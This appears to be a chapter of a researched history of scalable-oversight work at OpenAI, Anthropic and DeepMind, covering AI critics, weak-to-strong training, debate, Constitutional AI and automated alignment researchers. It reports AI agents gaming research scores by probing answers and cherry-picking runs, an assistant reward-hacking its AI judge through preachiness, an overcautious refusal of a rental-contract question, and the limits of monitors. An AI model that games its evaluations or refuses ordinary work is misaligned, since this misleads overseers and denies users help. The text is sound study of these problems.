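OpenAI had published its main evidence for the second part two months before the plan. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. For example, one summary described the setting of a story about a king called Steve as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

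The researchers asked labellers to write as many criticisms of each summary as they could. Labellers who also saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore, found about 50% more flaws. For summaries written by the model, the share in which labellers found fault rose from 54% without help to 78% with it, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Some of the additional criticisms might have been bad suggestions that labellers accepted, so the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to notice. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of the criticisms made without help to be valid, and 71% of those made with it.

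The model helped, but labellers who used it still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy, since a labeller could do it in about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues warned that the benefit might not carry over to work that is hard to judge.

The researchers also tested whether the model pointed out every flaw it could detect. They had trained the same model to say whether a summary contained a flaw, without identifying it. They then compared two ways of choosing between two summaries of the same text. In the first, the model picked the summary it thought less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticized both summaries, a person judged how serious the criticisms were, and the summary with the less serious criticism was chosen. If the first method picks better summaries, the model has probably detected flaws that it did not point out.

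On summaries, the first way picked better, and its advantage did not shrink as the models got larger. The researchers found a similar gap on a logic puzzle, but the opposite on addition and reading comprehension. The result for summaries looks like a small, measurable case of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. But part of it may have a simpler explanation, since the model could have recognized a careless labeller's writing style and guessed that the summary had a flaw without knowing what it was.

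Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticize their own summaries improved even faster, a more encouraging result for recursive reward modeling. Saunders and colleagues did not think this trend would necessarily continue, and they had not tested whether it would hold under reinforcement learning.

### The launch of Superalignment

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, led by Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the goal as "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by mid-2027. A solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

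The team planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To align this researcher, the team would train it with AI-assisted evaluation and study its behaviour on tasks that people could not supervise. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

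OpenAI also promised computing power, but worded the promise in two ways. It opened the announcement by "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later in the announcement, it promised 20% of that compute "over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. The second wording let OpenAI spread the compute over four years and did not require it to give all of it to Superalignment.

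The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, praised the pledge as a serious commitment but was deeply sceptical of the plan because he could not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. An automated researcher can help align its successors, but the team would have to align the first one without its help. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2022 that the plan would save little work if aligning the first one was as hard as aligning any other human-level system.

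### Weak supervisors and strong students

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all try to make the overseer better. In December 2023 Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked instead how well a capable model can turn out when its overseer is poor. They had no superhuman model to test, so they used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. For each task, they did three things:

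1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the fully trained strong model that weak supervision closes:

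$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the answers right, the large model trained on the small model's labels gets 72%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 80%. The PGR is then $(72 - 60)/(80 - 60) = 0.6$. The PGR is 0 if the large model trained on the small model's labels does no better than the small model, and 1 if it does as well as the large model trained on correct answers.

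Burns and colleagues argue that a large student model can outperform the supervisor whose answers it is trained on because it has already learned most of what it needs in its original training, and the labels only have to show it which task to do. For example, a supervisor that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable might get the sarcastic ones wrong. A large model that can recognise sarcasm may learn to identify favourable reviews more easily than to predict which ones the supervisor would call favourable.

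The Alignment Research Center had worried about the second outcome, which it called the human simulator. With unlimited data, a student that fits the labels perfectly would copy every mistake in them and have a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. The researchers tested the models on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task reward models are trained for.

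| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for trusting its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were closer in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
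| Predicting people's preferences | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on ChatGPT conversations without the human ratings |

The largest improvement was on the language questions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where the labels disagreed. Suppose the supervisor's label is "no" but the student's own best guess is "yes". If training gives the label a weight of one quarter and the guess a weight of three quarters, the student minimizes its penalty

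$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\ln(1-p) - \tfrac{3}{4}\ln p$$

by giving "yes" a probability of $p = 0.75$, so it still answers "yes". With the label alone, training would push $p$ towards 0. This helps only if the student's confident guesses are usually right. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was not much larger than its supervisor.

The researchers had the small model train a somewhat larger one, which then trained a still larger one, and so on. This is close to the bootstrapping that Christiano had proposed in 2014, though no human took part and the overseer got no help from the model it was training. Training in stages worked better on chess than having the small model train the largest one directly, but it made little difference on the language questions and none on predicting preferences.

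The poor result on preferences is the most worrying, because RLHF depends on a reward model. Burns and colleagues took it as evidence that RLHF would probably work badly for superhuman models without new techniques. Extra training on conversations raised the PGR by only 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers also measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train another model against them. Stiennon and colleagues had shown that a model trained this way learns to exploit the reward model's errors, so even a high PGR would not prove that a reward model was safe to use.

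The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned to reproduce the bad labels. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

Burns and colleagues gave two main reasons why their results might be too optimistic. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from so much human writing, and so might easily imitate a human supervisor. The students in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small models.

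The other reason is that the students had probably seen good human answers to similar questions in their original training. The largest models could do many of the language tasks well after seeing just five examples. Human text contains no superhuman answers, so superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out. To begin studying this problem, the researchers used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a model that had learned from images without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet.

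They added that small models may make different kinds of mistakes from people, and that future AI may learn differently from today's. As one check, they suggested having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest available models.

Later theory supports some of their findings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well a student model can perform. It concludes that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. It also concludes that too much training on the supervisor's labels harms the student's performance. If this also holds for human supervisors, learning from poor oversight cannot fully replace better oversight.

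### CriticGPT

OpenAI published two more of the team's studies in June and July 2024, after disbanding the team. The first, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), returned to AI criticism with a stronger model and a more realistic task. The researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written.

Training a critic this way requires people to judge its criticisms, which is hard if they do not know what is wrong with the code. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The same contractors then compared several criticisms of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good criticism should mention. To keep the bugs subtle, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts.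 Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

In one example, ChatGPT wrote code meant to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that someone could get round this by giving another folder a similar name. A file in "/safedir-private", for instance, would pass the check.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs, and raters preferred its reviews more than 80% of the time. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews. Some contractors also did not know the specialized code libraries involved.

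The advantage was smaller for mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, where raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews 63% of the time. It is unclear whether the alternative was human reviews, as the paper's abstract states, or ChatGPT's reviews, as OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) states.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs but raises more false alarms, and the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone. But their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, so the contractors helped mainly by removing bad criticisms.

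The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the answer had one serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critic, second labellers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but it shows that a critic can direct people to mistakes in real training data.

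McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on the improved judgments, which they said would have been the ideal test but was too expensive. Assistance could make training worse, because labellers who all rely on the same critic tend to share its mistakes. The test code was also short, with each bug confined to one place. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it was starting to build critics like this one into its labelling process.

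### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make a model's work itself easier to judge. They first showed why this might be necessary by training a model on school mathematics problems and rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from before this training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

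As a remedy, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which had taken about a thousandth as much computing to train. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier accepted, but these had to be correct when it was instructed to be helpful and incorrect when it was instructed to be sneaky. The researchers added the new sneaky solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so the same trick was less likely to work again.

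In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third round, its error was subtler. It multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15, and did the remaining arithmetic correctly to reach 75.

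After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's. The prover was also more accurate than the original model, but gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained purely for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a "legibility tax". Christiano had worried about this kind of loss in 2017, because it gives developers a reason to skip the safer method. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid it by first training one model to get the answers right, then training a second to rewrite its solutions so that they are easy to check.

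Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. If this holds more widely, developers could make AI's work easier to check without asking people to rate its clarity. They also reported that people found later sneaky solutions harder to catch, but the evidence came from a pilot study with design flaws. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than usual, and the solutions were hard for people to follow when the verifier was as large as the prover. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed this.

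The method also depends on knowing the correct answers, which the researchers used to train both models. It therefore makes solutions clearer on problems that developers can already grade, and nobody had yet shown that it would work on problems they cannot grade.

### The end of the team

In November 2023, a month before the weak-to-strong paper came out, the board of OpenAI's non-profit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Sutskever publicly regretted his part, and Altman got his job back. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work.

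In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited about six unnamed people who knew the Superalignment team's work. They said Sutskever no longer helped run the team, and they believed he had been the only member with enough influence inside the company to win arguments about computing power.

They also said the team never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It had a share of the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. Five of them said the problem got worse after the board crisis, while another said it had existed from the start. One recalled that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year.

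In May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people. Leike wrote that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

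| | On computing power | On OpenAI's priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | In recent months, the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Kahn's unnamed sources | The team got far less than 20%, and executives routinely refused requests for more | The team lost its influence when Sutskever stopped work |
| OpenAI | It did not respond to Kahn's request for comment | Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work must "match the stakes of each new model" |

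Leike and the unnamed staff agree about the shortage, and OpenAI did not publicly deny it. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise. If it had spread the 20% evenly over four years, it would have owed about 4% by May 2024, and Kahn's sources gave no figure showing whether the team had received that much. OpenAI could also have counted safety work by other teams. Even so, a company that intended to keep the promise had little reason to keep refusing a team so far below its share.

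Altman and Brockman also said they wanted to closely test the models OpenAI was developing, whereas Superalignment had tried to prepare for models that did not yet exist. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Salib (2024) considered whether OpenAI had simply stopped needing the team. He rejected this explanation because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to other well-paid work at the company. This is a good argument against the work having become obsolete, but the two sides may have honestly disagreed about which research was useful. Salib argued that even in that case, it was irresponsible to disband the team less than a year after founding it.

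More people left over the summer, including Burns, Kirchner and Wu, three of the main researchers on the weak-to-strong paper, and Schulman, who had helped write the 2022 plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were still at OpenAI. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that those who left had not coordinated and that he thought people were "individually giving up", though he could not speak for all of them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

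Some of those who stayed at OpenAI joined other teams, where they could work on similar projects. Leike continued his oversight research at Anthropic. In May 2024 OpenAI created a safety and security committee to make recommendations about all its projects, but the committee was not a research team. By 2026 OpenAI was working towards an automated AI researcher, a broader goal than the automated alignment researcher that Superalignment had set out to build.

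## Anthropic's oversight research, 2021–2026

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei had expected good behaviour to carry over to larger models, and Geoffrey Irving had doubted it. Irving still doubted it in 2026, and gave 80,000 Hours the example of Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed inoffensive but it readily wrote racist poems.

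The interviewer suggested that a more capable model would not make such a mistake. Irving agreed that generalization may improve with capability, but thought AI companies were relying on it too heavily. He said a current Claude model had just refused to help with a question about his rental contract, apparently mistaking the question for a cyberattack.

The disagreement affects which cases people need to supervise. If a model's good behaviour carries over from cases people understand to cases they don't, supervising the ones they understand is enough. Otherwise, they also need a way to judge the rest. Researchers at Amodei's company, Anthropic, have tried both approaches.

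### Sandwiching

Such methods are awkward to test because the overseers must be unable to judge the task, but someone must know the right answers to tell whether the method worked. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested a solution in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the overseers and that of the people who know the answers.

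For example, researchers could train a model to translate between English and French using feedback from people fluent in both languages. They would then ask people who know only one of the languages, and have at most a dictionary for the other, to get equally good translations from the model. These people could split up the work or train other models to explain things to them. If their results matched those of the fluent speakers, the method would have made up for what they don't know.

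One reader of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* objected that people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer would. Cotra agreed that results that look good but aren't were a major danger, and she endorsed the reader's rule that the experts should contribute nothing to the training. She also conceded that her projects were not designed to catch a model that behaves well in training and turns against people later. She hoped that milder forms of this behavior would appear first, in models too weak to do much harm.

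Bowman and colleagues ran the first test in 2022, using two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of questions from practice exams, up to professional level. QuALITY's questions are about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the researchers allowed only five minutes per question. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes, and they received no instructions on how to use it.

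| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| The model, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone. Participants learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked whether each possible answer was true or false, and restarted the conversation each time so that the assistant could not defend its last reply. For the stories, they asked the assistant for quotations and looked them up in the text.

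The experiment was small, and its design somewhat favoured the method. Each set had five participants, and the researchers excluded one participant from each set who had beaten the model without help. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, so people could learn which tactics worked. Someone overseeing a system that knows more than any person would not get this feedback.

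Participants were also too confident. In 84 of the MMLU votes, the group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%. At that level, about one of the 84 answers should have been wrong, but about 16 were. This overconfidence is a more serious failing than the remaining gap in accuracy, because the aim of scalable oversight is to know when to trust an answer.

### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, Anthropic published a very different method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking anyone to label answers as harmful. Instead, they used AI judgments based on a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. They started from a model that people had trained only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything.

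1. The researchers gave this model a request meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommended an app.
2. They asked it to criticize its answer according to a principle picked at random from a list of 16, and then to rewrite the answer. The new version advised against the plan because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. They did this four times for each request.
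3. They trained a fresh language model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model wrote two answers to each of about 183,000 requests. Another model read each pair alongside a randomly chosen principle, such as to prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and estimated the probability that each answer was the better one.
5. They trained a reward model on these judgments and on about 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness, then trained the assistant against it as in ordinary RLHF.

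The fourth step needed an adjustment when the judging model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, because it then became almost certain of every choice and the assistant learned to give extreme answers. Bai and colleagues solved this by keeping the probabilities between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model has to separate two answers by $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ points to fit a 99% preference, but only by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.4$ points to fit a 60% preference. The reward model can therefore still learn which answer is better without having to fit a large difference in reward for any single judgment.

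Crowdworkers found the finished assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels, and it almost never dodged a question. But the new method had an advantage in this comparison because Anthropic had changed its instructions to workers. When it collected the human labels, it asked workers to pick the less harmful answer, which rewarded a model for refusing to discuss anything sensitive. By the final test, it was telling workers to prefer answers in which the model explained its objections.

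The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, skipping them made little difference to the rewritten answers. With too much training, the assistant reward-hacked the AI judge by becoming preachy or adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile requests.

Constitutional AI clearly counts as scalable oversight in the 2016 sense of the term, where the problem is too little human attention, because a page of principles replaced tens of thousands of human labels. It fits the later sense less well, where the problem is that people cannot judge an answer. Most people can see that advice on shoplifting is harmful, so the experiment did not test that problem.

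A written principle does not supply knowledge that the judge lacks. The developers of the house-survey system could tell an AI judge to prefer the summary that leaves out no serious defect. That might well fix their problem, since the judge could read all sixty pages. But if the judge did not recognize damp as serious, the principle would change nothing, and the developers would have no label from anyone who recognized it. Bai and colleagues stated that the supervisor has to become more capable along with the system it supervises, and has to remain aligned. Their method depends on this condition but does not ensure it. They also warned that developers who need less human feedback may release systems that people have hardly observed.

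### Debates between copies of Claude

Anthropic's debate project tried to help a judge who lacked information. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described debate as the main agenda he was pursuing with colleagues at Anthropic and New York University. He wanted a method for getting reliable answers to questions that no person could answer alone, even if the method left some unanswered.

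Anthropic's version of debate dropped some of the structure that OpenAI had developed in its human trials. The judge reads the whole argument, and no rule narrows the dispute to one point. The judge also practises extensively on questions with known answers, and may decline to decide if neither side makes a complete case. The option to decline was partly a response to obfuscated arguments, since a judge who cannot find the flaw in one no longer has to accept it, but it also means that some true answers will never win.

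Ansh Radhakrishnan led the experiments with language models and reported them in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan had each debater write a single argument without seeing the other's. The debaters were copies of Claude 2 that could read a story from the QuALITY dataset. The judge, also based on Claude 2, saw only the question, two possible answers, the arguments and any quotations that a program had checked against the story.

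The debaters' reward came from the judge's confidence. If the judge gives answer A a probability $p$, the debater arguing for A receives

$$r_A = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the other receives $-r_A$. At 75% confidence in A, the rewards are about 1.1 and −1.1. At 50%, both are zero. Radhakrishnan at first added a separate score for the quality of each argument, but found that training worked about as well without it.

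Over 50 steps of training, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge who saw no arguments got about 67% right, so debate added roughly 6 points at the start and 11 at the end. This is encouraging because the debaters were also becoming more persuasive, including when they argued for the wrong answer.

Other results were less encouraging. Debate is supposed to become more reliable as the debaters improve, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their skill and the judge's accuracy. When one debater was much stronger than the other, the judge often sided with the stronger one, although the trained judge did so less. The debaters also didn't reply to each other, so the experiment left out the exchange of objections that is supposed to expose a lie.

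An audience member at Bowman's talk asked why he did not use something closer to peer review, in which authors defend what they believe. Bowman replied that nobody can assume a model will choose the side it believes. He compared debate to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. He was less sure about the judges, because people might have blind spots that practice would not remove, and he knew of little good evidence about how serious these were.

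Radhakrishnan thought the results justified further work at Anthropic, and planned to add more tasks, bring in human judges and test debate against deliberately scheming models. The problem that had limited the project to single arguments remained in 2026, when Irving said that models become much less accurate after a few turns of adversarial argument.

### From missing labels to automated researchers

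Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024. In 2025, researchers there worked on unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out a model's existing knowledge without human labels. The method searches for answers that are consistent with each other, assuming that a model's knowledge is more consistent than its mistakes. For example, a model that gives the first of two answers an 80% chance of being better should give that answer the same 80% when someone swaps their order. Researchers can check this without knowing which answer is better. But a model that consistently reports what people believe would also pass such checks, so consistency alone does not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

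In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which gave AI agents the weak-supervision problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had posed in 2023. Unsupervised elicitation was one of the study's baselines. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, both former members of the Superalignment team, were among the co-authors. A month earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had presented an agent that automatically reduces safety failures such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

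Wen and colleagues used a small language model to supervise one about eight times larger. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results. They reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

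One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimates when the weak supervisor is likely to be wrong. Suppose the supervisor prefers answer B, but the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on questions like this one, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

so the method trains the strong model towards A, against the supervisor's label. If the strong model had given A only a 52% chance, the result would be about 0.42 and the label would stand.

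When the researchers tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved results by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The underlying model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers suspected that they had not elicited those preferences well. The method did better on new tasks with the original small models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that its performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made results on code worse.

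The comparison with the two researchers was uneven because the agents worked for a total of 800 hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some went further and changed a single prediction to see whether the score rose, which reveals the right answer to that question. Agents also trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. On the coding task, where the model was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program instead.

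None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries. The case still shows that reward hacking can occur in safety research itself when AI agents do the research, so those agents need oversight too.

### Ten failures that researchers can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider range of problems. They chose ten failures for which they could assemble public tests: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, obeying instructions hidden in data, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small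 open model. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new training closed. They then combined the $n$ results with a geometric mean:

$$\left(c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_n\right)^{1/n}$$

If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. Using the geometric mean makes it harder for an agent to get a high score by doing well only on the easy tests.

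The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a further test the agents never saw. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. This is better evidence of transfer than the earlier study produced, though the largest of these models were small by 2026 standards.

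For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues warned against treating this as a direct comparison. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human ideas closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

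The safety gains may also have come with a loss in the ability to follow instructions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following. Scores for instruction following still fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check missed these losses because it used only 200 instruction-following prompts, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

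The researchers found less cheating than in the earlier study, either because the agents cheated less often or because more of it went undetected. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly cases where an agent retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers reported none of the 39 as successes. The monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor might share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also noted that the agents were not trying hard to hide what they were doing.

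They also had a weaker system help train a stronger one, which was closer to what Christiano had imagined in 2014. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, so the scores do not show that the models were almost equally safe.

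### Where the measurements stop

Chen and colleagues restricted their claims to failures that a test can measure. They contrasted these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge. A test can score an agent's work on sycophancy, but an agent's proposal for a new way of overseeing superhuman systems can be scored only if someone can tell whether it works, and a person who judges wrongly may let a dangerous error through.

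Wen's study seems to cross this line, since weak supervision is a scalable oversight problem, but the researchers had the correct labels and used them to calculate every PGR. Without those labels, the agents would have had nothing to optimize. Anthropic hopes to overcome this limitation by using better weak supervision methods to train agents on "fuzzier" work, such as planning a research project. A method found on tasks with known answers would then have to keep working on tasks without them, and Irving distrusts that kind of generalization.

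*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents' mistakes on hard-to-supervise work will be harder to catch than those made by humans. Training will tend to leave the errors that reviewers miss, and these may not look like human mistakes. People may also be unable to evaluate some arguments. Agents built from the same model may make the same mistake, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers.

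Wen and colleagues reported that checking their agents' ideas had so far taken people much less time than inventing them would have. This supports an assumption behind OpenAI's 2022 plan, which was that alignment research is easier to review than to produce. Wen and colleagues expected this difference to shrink if developers rewarded agents only for results, and proposed training agents to explain their work in ways people can follow. OpenAI's 2024 experiments with mathematics solutions suggest that such training would make the agents somewhat less accurate.

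## Google DeepMind's path to amplified oversight, 2019–2026

When Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021, most of the work on recursive reward modeling moved there too, and OpenAI relied on the method in its 2022 plan. DeepMind's two main oversight studies of 2022 used reward models but not the chain of assistants Leike had proposed. Irving, who had come to DeepMind from OpenAI, worked on both. The researchers trained the model to write answers that were easier for a person to judge, instead of training separate assistants to help the person judge them.

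### Answers with quotations

A language model can invent a convincing answer, and a rater who wants to check it may have to research the question from scratch. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model, GopherCite, to quote evidence for its answers. The system sends each question to Google Search. The model reads the pages that come back, then writes a short answer and a quotation from one of them. The software allows only quotations that match the page word for word.

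Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers, and a reward model learned from about 33,000 of these comparisons.

On short factual questions, raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, compared with 84% for answers and passages that people had selected. On questions that needed an explanation, the figure was 67%. GopherCite achieved these results by generating many answers and using the reward model to select one, whereas its first attempts scored 50% on the factual questions and 46% on those that needed an explanation.

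GopherCite could also output "I don't know" when the reward model gave its best answer a low score. When it attempted 70% of the short questions, about 90% of its answers were good. Out of 100 questions, that is about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, compared with 80 and 20 when it attempted them all. It withheld 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more harm than a missing one.

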